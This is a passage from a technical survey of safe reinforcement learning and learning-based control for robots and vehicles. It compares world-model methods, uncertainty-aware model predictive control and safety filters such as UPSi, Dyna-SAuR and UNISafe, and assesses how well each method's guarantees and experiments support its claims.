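LAMBDA has the same gap between its final costs and its costs during training. Its final policies met the budget of 25 on all six tasks, but its average cost per 1,000 training steps was between 34 and 46 on five of them. On the sixth, a box-pushing task that it failed to learn, the average was 17. As et al. left open the problem of satisfying the constraint during learning. Among these methods, only CERL has direct evidence of staying within budget throughout training, from its cost curves.

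### SafeDojo: learning from predicted video

Another way to avoid real collisions during training is to do all the policy learning inside the model. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It fine-tunes Wan 2.2, a video generator, to predict what a robot arm's camera will see after each action. The training data for each set of four tasks are 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. Policy learning then repeats these steps:

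1. Simulate 16 attempts at the same instruction, in blocks of eight actions.
2. Use one classifier to score task success from the predicted images, and another to estimate the probability of a collision at each step.
3. Define an attempt's cost as the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities.
4. Make actions from attempts with above-average reward more likely, and those from attempts with above-average cost less likely. A multiplier weights the cost, rising when the average cost exceeds 0.2 and falling when it is lower.

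The table compares SafeDojo with three methods on 16 simulated tasks with obstacles. AEGIS corrects unsafe actions while the robot is running, SafeVLA is a model-free method with a cost constraint, and WMPO learns in a world model but has no cost constraint. Safe success means completing the task without a collision.

| Method | Task success | Safe success | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
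| AEGIS | 32% | 29% | 82% |
| SafeVLA | 54% | 45% | 71% |
| WMPO | 61% | 45% | 64% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 73% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success comes mostly from completing more tasks, since the two avoided collisions about equally often. SafeDojo collided in 27% of episodes, and in 66% on its worst task. When the obstacles were in positions not used in training, SafeDojo's safe success was 49.6% and SafeVLA's was 49.5%.

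The predicted cost is a poor guide to these collision rates. On one task, the final policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet the policy collided in 28% of episodes. The paper cautions that meeting the limit on this substitute cost does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint.

On real robot arms, SafeDojo achieved 70% safe success across five tasks, compared with 36% for SafeVLA, with ten trials per task for each method. The real-world training data consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so the robots didn't have to collide to learn, which is a practical advantage over trial and error on the robot. But SafeDojo learned what collisions look like in simulation, and it has no uncertainty estimate to flag real scenes that differ too much from the simulated ones.

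### Do the ablations credit the uncertainty term?

No ablation of the robust cross-entropy method removes or replaces only the worst-case cost, so the effect of that cost has not been measured separately. The competing method used the same ensemble but differed in two other ways: it did not discard unsafe sequences, and it discounted future cost much less steeply. The paper attributes the robust method's advantage to discarding unsafe sequences. Near a hazard, most sampled sequences may be unsafe, and a planner that keeps some of them shifts its next samples towards the hazard. Discarding them would help even with a single network instead of an ensemble.

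A more relevant test comes from LAMBDA, where As et al. replaced the upper estimates of reward and cost with averages over the five sampled models. The original version generally found safer policies with higher reward, and the averaging version failed one task completely. This supports the use of model uncertainty, but the change removed both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost, so the gain in safety can't be credited to pessimism alone.

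CERL changed the optimiser, the uncertainty estimate and the treatment of reward without testing each change separately. As and colleagues believe that the optimiser was crucial. The later ActSafe experiment that replaced the log barrier supports this view.

SPOWL's tests come closest to isolating pessimism about cost. Its model contains several networks that estimate long-run cost, and Latyshev and colleagues compared using the highest estimate with using the average. Using the highest estimate in the policy's constraint was generally safer, but on two tasks it reduced reward without improving safety. Using it in the training targets for the cost networks led to overestimation and worse policies. SPOWL uses the average in both places. However, the networks share one dynamics model, so their predictions can differ on how costly a situation is but not on where an action leads.

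SafeDreamer's low final costs show that an uncertainty term is not necessary for good results on these benchmarks, probably because agents in Safety Gym can collide thousands of times during training, which gives the model plenty of data about hazards. Accounting for uncertainty made a large difference in Seo and colleagues' tests without failure data. An uncertainty term should therefore matter most when an agent must learn without crashing, so benchmarks that allow crashes are poorly suited to measuring its value.

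## Model predictive control with learned dynamics

An agent that must learn without crashing needs to be able to stay safe after every action. Checking a short plan for collisions does not guarantee this, as the earlier example of the car with an 8-step planner showed. Control engineers have methods that guarantee it in model predictive control (MPC), and several groups have adapted them to learned models. The adapted methods usually constrain every state instead of the expected cost, so in this section a violation means entering a forbidden state.

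### The planning problem

At each time step t, the controller measures the state s_t and chooses actions a_0, …, a_{H−1} to

maximise r(ŝ_0, a_0) + … + r(ŝ_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

subject to

- ŝ_0 = s_t and ŝ_{k+1} = μ(ŝ_k, a_k),
- ŝ_k + e ∈ X for every error e in E_k,
- ŝ_H + e ∈ X_f for every error e in E_H.

Here ŝ_k is the state that the learned model predicts k steps ahead, X is the set of allowed states, and E_k contains the possible prediction errors after k steps. The controller applies a_0, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

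Constraint tightening, a terminal set and recursive feasibility together keep the system safe over time. The tightened constraints keep the predicted state far enough inside the constraint set X that the real state is inside too. The plan must end in a terminal set X_f, where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. Recursive feasibility means that if the optimization problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. The usual proof builds the next plan by dropping the first action of the current plan and adding one action of the known controller at the end.

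For the car, the simplest terminal set is standing still, and the known controller keeps the brakes on. If a 20-step plan ends at rest, the 19 actions left after the first step still bring the car to rest, and holding the brakes for one more step completes a new 20-step plan. With this terminal set, a short horizon limits the car's speed instead of causing a crash. If the brakes may give only 3 m/s² and the plan covers 8 steps of 0.05 seconds, the car can't exceed 1.2 m/s, because it must be able to stop within 0.4 seconds.

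A designer who knows more about the dynamics can use a larger terminal set. For example, if the designer knows that the brakes always decelerate the vehicle by at least 3 m/s², the set can include every state in which at least v²/6 metres remain before the barrier, where v is the speed in m/s. The same 8-step planner can then drive at 3 m/s until the barrier is 1.5 m away.

A learned model complicates the proof of recursive feasibility. The car never ends up exactly where the model predicted, so the old margins must be large enough to cover the difference. New data also change μ, so a plan that was feasible under the old model may be infeasible under the updated one.

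### How large the margin must be

Suppose the car brakes from 3 m/s and the learned model predicts a deceleration of 4.5 m/s². As in the earlier example, its uncertainty is σ = 0.03 m/s per step with β = 2.5, so the real deceleration may be anywhere from 3 to 6 m/s².

| Steps ahead | Predicted distance | Longest plausible distance | Margin needed | Margin if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
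| 4 | 0.51 m | 0.54 m | 0.03 m | 0.02 m |
| 8 | 0.84 m | 0.96 m | 0.12 m | 0.05 m |
| 12 | 0.99 m | 1.26 m | 0.27 m | 0.09 m |
| 20 | 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.11 m |

The margin grows with the square of time at first, because a constant error in deceleration increases the speed error at every step, and the speed error accumulates into an error in distance.

The last column treats the errors at different steps as independent and allows a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. This understates the error, as it did with the constant sideways drift, because the floor's grip is the same at every step. If the barrier is 1.2 m away, a planner with the 0.11 m margin accepts this plan, and the car hits the barrier on a dusty floor.

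Choosing the worst error separately at every step has the opposite fault. Suppose the car accelerates from rest for 0.4 seconds and then brakes for 0.4 seconds, and grip limits both the acceleration and the braking to the same unknown value b. Whatever b is, the car ends at rest after 0.16b metres, which is at most 0.96 m. The step-by-step worst case combines b = 6 while accelerating with b = 3 while braking. The car then travels 1.20 m and is still moving at 1.2 m/s, which is impossible for any single value of b.

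### Cautious MPC and the miniature race car

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, describe a fast approximation. They start from a simple physical model, fit a Gaussian process (GP) to its errors, and treat the predicted state at every step as normally distributed. In one dimension, the variance follows

V_{k+1} = A²V_k + σ²(ŝ_k, a_k) + σ_w²,

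where A is the rate at which the predicted next state changes with the current one, and σ_w² is the noise variance. To keep the car's position below a limit, the planner keeps the mean at least q√V_k below it. With q = 2, the chance of crossing the limit is 2.3% at each step, if the approximation is right. But adding the variances treats the GP's errors at different steps as independent, so the margin can be too small, as in the last column of the table. Hewing and colleagues knowingly gave up strict guarantees in exchange for speed.

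They tested the method on a real remote-controlled miniature race car that needs a new action every 20 milliseconds. The car first drove with the physical model alone and had several small collisions with the track boundary. They trained the GP on 325 data points from these drives. To keep the computation fast, the controller summarised these data at each step with 10 points along its previous plan.

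| | Physical model only | With the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car also drove more consistently and had fewer collisions. These results are valuable because they come from hardware at high speed, but they are weak evidence about how much the safety margin helped. The GP also improved the mean prediction, and Hewing and colleagues did not test the better prediction without the margin. The margin was also small, at one standard deviation for the first 20 of 30 planned steps and zero after that. Near a straight boundary, a margin of one standard deviation leaves up to a 16% chance of crossing at each step. The controller had no terminal set.

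In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, the GP started with no real data and learned during the dive. A standard linear controller violated the vehicle's pitch-angle limit in both manoeuvres that tested this limit, and the GP controller did better.

### Ellipsoids that contain every plausible trajectory

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, keep the strict guarantee. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, also combines a prior model h with a GP for its error, but it computes a region that must contain the real state. In one dimension and without feedback, the region is an interval around the prediction, and its half-width follows

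e_{k+1} = |h′|e_k + βσ + L_g e_k + ½L_h e_k².

The first term carries the existing uncertainty forward, and the second adds the GP's error bound at the centre of the interval. The third accounts for the unknown error varying across the interval, at a rate of at most L_g. The last accounts for the curvature of h, whose slope h′ changes at a rate of at most L_h.

With several state dimensions, the regions are ellipsoids. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the algorithm encloses the sum in a slightly larger ellipsoid at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP bound holds at all inputs at once, so the real trajectory stays inside the ellipsoids at every step.

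Koller and colleagues require every plan to end in a safe region where a known backup controller works. If the solver fails to find a new plan, which they do not rule out, the system follows the rest of the last successful plan and then switches to the backup controller. This is enough to prove that a system starting in the safe region stays safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

SafeMPC can also plan two trajectories that share their first action. The first is certified to return to the safe region. The second, which needs no such guarantee, pursues the task over a longer horizon using an approximation that takes less computation.

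Koller and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a weak motor, like the one in the Lyapunov experiment. They trained the GP on 25 samples from the safe region, then let the algorithm search for informative states. With a horizon of one step, it could barely leave the safe region. Four steps worked best. With five, the ellipsoid at the end of the plan was so large that it rarely fitted inside the safe region until the model had improved. The second trajectory greatly increased the information gathered in 200 steps without resets, except at the one-step horizon.

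The experiment used β = 2 instead of the larger theoretical value, so it did not test the full guarantee. The method also needs bounds on how smooth the unknown dynamics are, as well as a safe region with a backup controller, which Koller and colleagues say is difficult to find in general.

### Tubes and feedback

Part of the growth comes from planning a fixed list of actions, as if the car would not react to its own errors. Robust tube methods instead plan a central trajectory together with a feedback rule,

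a = a_k + K(s − ŝ_k),

which steers the real state s back towards the predicted state ŝ_k. The tube is the region around the central trajectory that the real state can't leave. SafeMPC has a version with this kind of feedback.

Feedback can help a lot. In the earlier table of compounding errors, reducing L from 1.1 to 0.9 cuts the worst-case error after 20 steps from 57 cm to 9 cm. The corrections use some of the available steering and braking, so the planner must reserve part of that range for them. Even with feedback, a method can still combine errors that no single floor could produce.

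### Sampling whole functions

*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr et al., 2024) avoids both faults by sampling complete dynamics functions from the GP, each a consistent guess about how the system behaves. The planner simulates the same action sequence in all N sampled functions, requires every resulting trajectory to satisfy the constraints, and optimises average performance.

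A function has infinitely many values, so the algorithm draws one only when a sampled trajectory reaches a new state, conditional on all the values already drawn for that function. If the sampled dynamics make the floor slippery in one place, it therefore stays slippery there for the whole plan.

On a simulated pendulum, the spread of 20 samples closely matched that of 200,000, while Cautious MPC's regions were much too small and Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids were much too large. In a driving simulation, the sampling controller safely overtook other vehicles, starting from 45 data points. One solver iteration took 32 milliseconds with 20 samples and 111 milliseconds with 80 on a powerful graphics card. The demonstration used two iterations per step, which took 64 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the car's 60-millisecond time step.

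The safety theorem in this paper covers a planner that checks every plausible function, not 20 of them. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, therefore ask how many samples are enough. Let q be a lower bound on the probability that one sampled function is within ε of the true dynamics at every input. Then

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − q)

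samples ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that at least one is that close. For δ = 0.001, this takes 73 samples if q is 10%, but 7.6 million if q is one in a million. A smaller ε makes q smaller, as does a true function that may lie far from the GP's mean.

The planner doesn't know which sample is the close one, so it puts a margin around all of them. If the noise never exceeds w̄, the real state after k steps is at most

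(ε + w̄)(1 + L + … + L^{k−1})

from the close sample's prediction, up to a fixed scaling factor. This is the earlier compounding bound, but ε is now only the error that sampling leaves over. If ε + w̄ is 1 mm instead of 1 cm, the margin after 20 steps at L = 1.1 is 5.7 cm instead of 57 cm.

The algorithm maintains recursive feasibility by discarding samples. After each step, it restarts every sample's prediction from the measured state and compares it with that sample's previous prediction. It removes any sample whose two predictions differ by more than is possible for the sample close to the true dynamics. This rule never removes the close sample, and the previous plan remains feasible for all the samples that are left. With a suitable terminal set, the system then satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

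In a simulated lane change, the sampled trajectories stayed close enough together to fit within the track over 51 steps, given enough samples. The tests used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. Ellipsoids like those of Koller and colleagues became too large to compute beyond 14 steps. In a separate pendulum simulation, 70 samples were enough for 99.9% confidence, and the controller balanced the pendulum without violating a constraint. But each solver iteration took 105 milliseconds, seven times the simulation's 15-millisecond time step, so this version would be too slow to control a real pendulum at that rate.

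The guarantee also needs a known bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics, a Lipschitz constant, bounded noise and a terminal controller that works for every sample. Both papers tested their controllers only in simulation. Vignola and colleagues later applied function sampling to policies trained between episodes, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at every time step.

### Exploring without resets

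MPC can also guarantee exploration. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) do this with SageMPC, which explores an area with unknown hazards. With high probability, it stays safe and explores sufficiently in finite time, but it requires an exact model of the system's dynamics.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler et al., 2025) removes that requirement. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and return to a known safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, it must also pass through a state where the uncertainty is large.

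Suppose the car plans a route that will reach the edge of a dusty patch if the tyres grip as well as the most favourable model predicts. If the car gets there, it measures the patch. If it ends up somewhere else, the favourable model was wrong about the floor along the way, and the deviation provides data about that part of the floor. The optimistic plan therefore provides new data in both cases.

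With high probability, the system stays safe throughout, and after a finite time its performance is close to the best it could safely learn to achieve. It learns from one continuous run without resets, and it must always be able to return to the safe set but doesn't have to do so. As with SafeOpt, the guarantee covers only behaviour that the system can reach through a connected series of safe policies. The designer must supply the initial safe set, the constraints, the smoothness constants and a bound on the noise. The achievable accuracy also depends on the size of the noise.

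The paper applies the method to car racing and to drone flight with aerodynamic effects. It reports that the method converges quickly to optimal policies without loss of safety.

### Neural ensembles with conformal margins

GP computations become slow with large datasets. Neural ensembles can learn from far more data but provide no error bound. Conformal prediction can supply one from held-out data. A simple version divides each held-out prediction error by the ensemble's disagreement at that input. If the 90th smallest of 99 ratios is 2.4, the planner allows for an error of 2.4 times the disagreement. In the earlier braking example, this gives stopping-distance margins of 2.4 cm on the dry floor and 58 cm in the dusty corner.

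The margin grows where the networks disagree more, but the 90% guarantee still covers only familiar conditions and one prediction at a time. If the planner adds up the chances of error across a 20-step plan, 90% confidence in the whole plan requires 99.5% confidence at each step, and therefore at least 199 held-out predictions.

The planner can undermine the guarantee, because a new plan may lead to states that the held-out data rarely cover. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) allows for this in a controller that plans around other agents. It divides the inputs into regions and computes a separate error bound for each. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the held-out data and real operation, raising the quantile by ρ preserves the guarantee. For 90% coverage, ρ = 0.05 means the planner uses the 95th smallest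 of 99 errors instead of the 90th, and no finite margin suffices once ρ reaches 0.1.

The method bounds ρ by assuming that the error distribution changes only gradually across inputs. Smaller regions then give a smaller ρ, but each contains fewer held-out data points.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) also targets conditions outside the training data. It combines conformal prediction with system level synthesis, a technique that optimises a plan together with the feedback that keeps the system near it.

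Another option is to adjust the margin during operation. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) points to adaptive conformal inference, which remains valid when conditions change in unknown ways. This method widens the margin after an error exceeds it and narrows it otherwise. But it guarantees only the long-run share of errors that fall within the margin, so a car that suddenly reaches ice could crash before the margin has widened.

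## Safety filters that override a learned policy

A model predictive controller handles both the task and safety in one optimisation problem. A safety filter separates them. Any policy can propose an action, including a half-trained neural network or a person with a joystick, and the filter admits the action only if a safe continuation exists, replacing it otherwise. The system can therefore stay safe while the policy is still learning, but its safety depends on the filter's model. As in the previous section, a violation or failure means entering a forbidden state.

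### The closest action with a safe continuation

The predictive safety filter, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger described in 2018, uses the constraints of model predictive control with a different objective. At each time step, the policy proposes an action π(s_t), and the filter chooses a plan a_0, …, a_{H−1} to

minimise ‖a_0 − π(s_t)‖²

subject to the plan staying within the allowed states X and ending in the terminal set X_f. The filter applies a_0 and solves the problem again at the next step. If the policy's action can begin a safe plan, the best a_0 is that action, and the filter changes nothing.

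Suppose a car is driving at 3 m/s toward a barrier 1.6 m away, and its brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s². The policy proposes to hold this speed for the next 0.05 seconds. The car would then be 1.45 m from the barrier and need 1.5 m to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal. The closest safe action is to brake at about 1 m/s². This leaves just enough room to stop, so the car will have to brake almost fully at the next step. The filter therefore doesn't restrict the policy until the last moment, which is good for learning but leaves no margin for errors that the constraints don't already cover.

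If the solver fails to find a plan, the filter, like SafeMPC, follows the H − 1 actions left in the last stored plan and then switches to the terminal set's known controller.

Designers have usually built safety filters on physical models or Gaussian processes. A filter that uses neural networks instead needs a way to determine where their predictions are reliable.

### UPSi: certainty as a constraint

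XMPSC, a 2024 filter by Gronauer and colleagues, plans with a probabilistic ensemble but has no defence against model exploitation. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) introduces UPSi, a filter that adds this defence by requiring the whole plan to stay where the networks' predictions agree.

UPSi measures certainty with the ratio that Infoprop uses to correct its rollouts,

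G = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σ_Δ²),

which is the share of the predicted variance that comes from noise. In the earlier braking example, G is 0.97 on the dry floor, above 0.99 on gravel and 0.16 in the dusty corner. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter accepts plans on dry floor and gravel and rejects any that enter the dusty corner. For a state with several dimensions, UPSi averages G over them.

UPSi also computes a reachable set for each step, a region meant to contain every state the system could be in. In one dimension and without feedback, this set is an interval around the mean prediction, and its half-width follows

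e_{k+1} = |F|e_k + √ε σ̄ + ½L_F e_k² + L_σ √ε e_k.

F is the slope of the learned dynamics, and √ε is the largest noise the designer allows for, in standard deviations. The last two terms account for the curvature of the dynamics and changes in the noise level across the interval. L_F and L_σ are upper bounds on how fast the slope and the noise level vary.

UPSi's formula has no term for model error. SafeMPC's formula had a similar structure, but its second term was the Gaussian process's error bound. UPSi's certainty constraint is supposed to make model error negligible, but with a threshold of 0.9, the spread of the networks' means can still be a third of the noise's standard deviation, or 7 cm on gravel.

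Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these sets contain every reachable state under three main assumptions. Wherever G passes the threshold, the networks must predict the mean correctly and never underestimate the noise. The noise must also be bounded, and the designer needs valid smoothness constants to compute the sets. Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove that the filter always finds a safe plan if it has one at the start. This requires further assumptions, including that the model never gets worse with new data and that a controller exists that keeps the system inside the terminal set. Training a neural network does not guarantee that any of these assumptions hold.

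The first theorem was tested by simulating a cart-pole 100,000 times, with known constants and a model trained on ample data. The computed sets contained all the trajectories.

The learning experiments used a simpler filter, and its designers acknowledge that it breaks the formal guarantees. It has no feedback, allows small constraint violations at a high penalty, and checks certainty only along the central trajectory. It also adds variances instead of interval widths, so its intervals grow more slowly. For example, if each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the filter allows for three standard deviations, the rigorous interval extends 30 cm on either side after ten steps, while the simplified one extends 9.5 cm.

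The table compares UPSi with XMPSC on three simulated tasks, with eight runs each. The first two rows of results give the share of training steps at which the filter found no plan. The next two give the lowest and highest shares of actions the filter changed during evaluation.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| No plan found, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
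| No plan found, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Solver time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.1 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi had fewer violations than XMPSC during training, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and earned about as much reward as the same learning algorithm without a filter. The larger gap on these harder tasks is consistent with XMPSC exploiting model errors, which are easier to find in more dimensions. But UPSi also intervened more, and no experiment removed only the certainty constraint. The solver is also currently too slow for real flight, since it takes ten seconds to compute each motor command.

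### Dyna-SAuR: learning where to draw the line

Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, avoids planning at every step by training a neural network to act as the filter. For each state, the network divides the possible actions with a plane and admits those on one side:

w · a ≥ b.

If the policy chooses an action outside the allowed set, the filter replaces it with the closest allowed action. A flat boundary for this set is appropriate when actions affect the next state linearly, as forces and torques often approximately do.

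The network describes the plane by a single vector g with a length between 0 and 1. With every action component scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the plane follows from

w = g/‖g‖ and b = (2‖g‖ − 1) · (|w_1| + |w_2| + …).

The direction of g determines which actions are safe, and its length determines how many actions the filter rejects. Suppose an action consists of throttle and steering, and g = (−0.75, 0). Then w = (−1, 0) and b = 0.5, so the throttle must be −0.5 or lower, which means braking at half strength or more. The filter changes a proposed action of (0.2, 0.3) to (−0.5, 0.3), leaving the steering unchanged. A shorter vector, g = (−0.1, 0), would rule out only throttle values above 0.8.

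This encoding was essential. When Eisele and colleagues let the network choose w and b directly, it did not learn a filter that was reliable and still allowed high rewards. Many choices of w and b describe the same plane, and others describe planes that lie entirely outside the range of possible actions.

The filter learns entirely from model rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the state is safe and the model is certain, meaning that the information lost in that step is within Infoprop's single-step limit. Leaving this region ends the rollout with a reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for the discount factor γ = 0.99 used in the experiments. A small penalty on the length of g discourages the filter from rejecting actions unnecessarily.

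A filter has to work with policies it was not trained on. During training, half of the proposed actions therefore come from the previous policy with added noise, and the other half are pure noise. Many rollouts start shortly before an earlier failure, where training improves the filter most, or in states from rollouts that earned a high reward, where excessive caution would reduce the reward. Starting all rollouts from the task's usual initial states led to more failures on the cart-pole.

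The complete loop gradually widens the region in which the agent may move.

1. Train the ensemble on all the real data so far.
2. Train a new filter in the model until it can't keep rollouts going any longer.
3. Train a new policy with this filter in place, using simulated rollouts and 40,000 real steps. The policy loses reward in proportion to how much the filter changes its actions, so it learns to propose safe ones.
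4. Add the real steps to the data and repeat.

Some of the new data come from the edge of the region where the model's uncertainty is low. The next model has low uncertainty over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

### Two orders of magnitude fewer failures, after a warm start

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run and earned more reward than the two other safe methods. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state dimensions and six motors had to walk forward without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR matched the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard model-free method with an adaptive penalty. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than every other method,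 though Infoprop without a filter earned the most reward.

The failure counts leave out the initial data. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 recorded steps on the cart-pole and four million on the walker, as many as in 100 rounds of its own loop. The data came from a stabilising controller with added noise, with every second action replaced by a random one. For the walker, the controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning agent. No safety constraint applied during this phase. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the model-free methods got the same number of practice steps before anyone counted their failures. But a real robot would need a safe source for those four million steps.

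The walker needs so much data because the filter has to evaluate half of a six-dimensional action space in every state, and the model must be accurate for all the actions the filter admits. The data can be narrow in other respects, since Dyna-SAuR learned a walking gait even though the data contained none.

On the cart-pole, where the initial data lay far from the goal, the certain region grew substantially and reward rose with it. On the walker, the region grew less and reward soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues regard expansion in high-dimensional systems as a limitation of the method. One likely reason is that the policy pursues only the task and, unlike in ActSafe's expansion stage, gets no reward for visiting the edge of the certain region.

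They also checked whether the model was accurate inside the certain region. In two slices of the cart-pole's state space, for the first five models of one run, every tested state and action inside the region had a one-step error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well beyond the region, so the filter was more cautious than necessary. This is encouraging for the cart-pole, but they did not run the same check for the walker.

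### UNISafe: uncertainty as a kind of failure

Both methods above need measured positions and speeds. UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, instead works from camera images, using a latent world model. For each internal state z, it learns a value V(z) that indicates whether the robot can still avoid failure.

A classifier first gives each state a margin ℓ(z), positive for safe states and negative for failures such as a fallen block. The values then follow from the safety Bellman equation,

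V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), max_a V(z_{t+1}) },

where z_{t+1} is the state that the model predicts after action a. With γ close to 1, V is the lowest margin along the best available trajectory. Suppose the current margin is 0.8. One action leads to margins of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3, and another to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The first has a higher total but ends in failure. The equation compares the lowest margins, −0.3 and 0.4, so V = 0.4 and the second action is better. A negative V means that the model predicts failure whatever the robot does.

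This calculation is only as good as the model. In the earlier example of a simulated car, the model predicted that the car would jump out of an obstacle it had never entered in the data, so V would be positive there. UNISafe therefore adds the model's uncertainty u to the state and replaces the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scale. The uncertainty u is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between several small networks that predict the next internal state, and conformal prediction on held-out data sets ε. If ε = 0.5, κ = 1 and u = 0.78, the margin is −0.28, however safe the predicted image looks.

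The Bellman equation propagates this negative margin back to earlier states, as it does for any other failure. V is therefore also negative in familiar states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar ones, so the filter can intervene while the model is still reliable.

While the robot is running, UNISafe predicts the next state under the proposed action. It allows the action if V at that state exceeds a small margin, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest V. UNISafe therefore replaces a rejected action entirely, whereas UPSi and Dyna-SAuR search for the smallest correction.

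### What the uncertainty term adds

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty term. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed clear of it and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. Over all safe starting positions, the two did about equally well, at 97% and 98%, because most positions don't test the filter.

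The filter also recognised more unsafe states when the uncertainty depended on the action. In a version of the task without any failure data, it recognised 56% of them when the detector received only the internal state and 87% when the detector also received the action.

The next table is again for the simulated block-pulling task, with 1,000 runs per filter. The third filter learned only from successful runs, so it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar.

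| Filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding uncertainty to the filter for known failures cut the failure rate by a third. Little else changed, so this is cleaner evidence for an uncertainty term than most of the planning methods provide. Success rose by only four points, so much of the improvement came from runs that ran out of time instead of failing. Two methods that learn cautious values without estimating uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of runs, which suggests that general caution works less well than estimating where the model is unreliable.

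Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real Franka robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The model learned from 720 recorded attempts, including 90 failures. When a person steered the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when the movements were erratic. The researchers also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Replayed actions can't adjust to the filter's corrections, so this comparison tests whether the filter blocks bad actions but not whether a person or policy could finish the task with its help.

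### Proofs and failure counts

The three methods differ in what they guarantee as well as how they work. UPSi has by far the strongest theorem, which guarantees that, under its assumptions, the system never enters a forbidden state and the filter never runs out of plans. In practice, however, the simplified filter ran out of plans in all three tasks, on up to 0.75% of steps. For the drone, the simplified sets covered only 40% of the predicted noise distribution, a value Frauenknecht and colleagues found by tuning. A guarantee would require far greater coverage.

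Dyna-SAuR comes with a lower bound on the expected time until failure. If V is the filter's value in a state, the expected number of steps is at least

log_γ( (1 − V(1 − γ)) / 2 ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 69 steps for a value of 0 and 298 steps for a value of 90. The bound holds for the true value in the model, but the filter has only a learned estimate of that value, and there is no proof that the real system lasts as long. The method still had at most one failure per run on the cart-pole.

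UNISafe's formal guarantee covers only its threshold, which limits false alarms on familiar data. The guarantee could hold even when the filter fails, as the filter did in 20% of runs with the blocks. Seo and colleagues state that they offer a statistical assurance for this component but not for the whole system.

These failure rates aren't a fair basis for ranking the filters, because pulling a block out of a stack using a camera is a very different task from balancing a pole with exact measurements. The rates show that the strength of a theorem is a poor guide to how a simplified implementation will perform. For these filters, the measured rates are better evidence, but only for conditions like those in the tests.

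### When the fallback is unfamiliar too

All three filters are designed to keep the system out of unfamiliar states, and they assume that it starts in a familiar one. A change in lighting, a worn tyre or a push can break this assumption. The filter must then choose a safe action in a state where its model is unreliable.

UPSi follows its last stored plan. For the drone, whose plans covered nine steps, this provides at most eight more actions. But if the system is in an unexpected state, the model probably mispredicted an earlier step, and the stored plan relies on the same model. When the plan runs out, the tested version applies the policy's own action unchecked. It can't rely on the original safe controller, because the terminal set has grown to include states where that controller may not work.

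Dyna-SAuR also doesn't train its filter to return to the region where the model is certain, because training rollouts end as soon as they leave it. Outside that region, the network still separates admitted from rejected actions with a plane, but it hasn't been trained on where to place the plane there.

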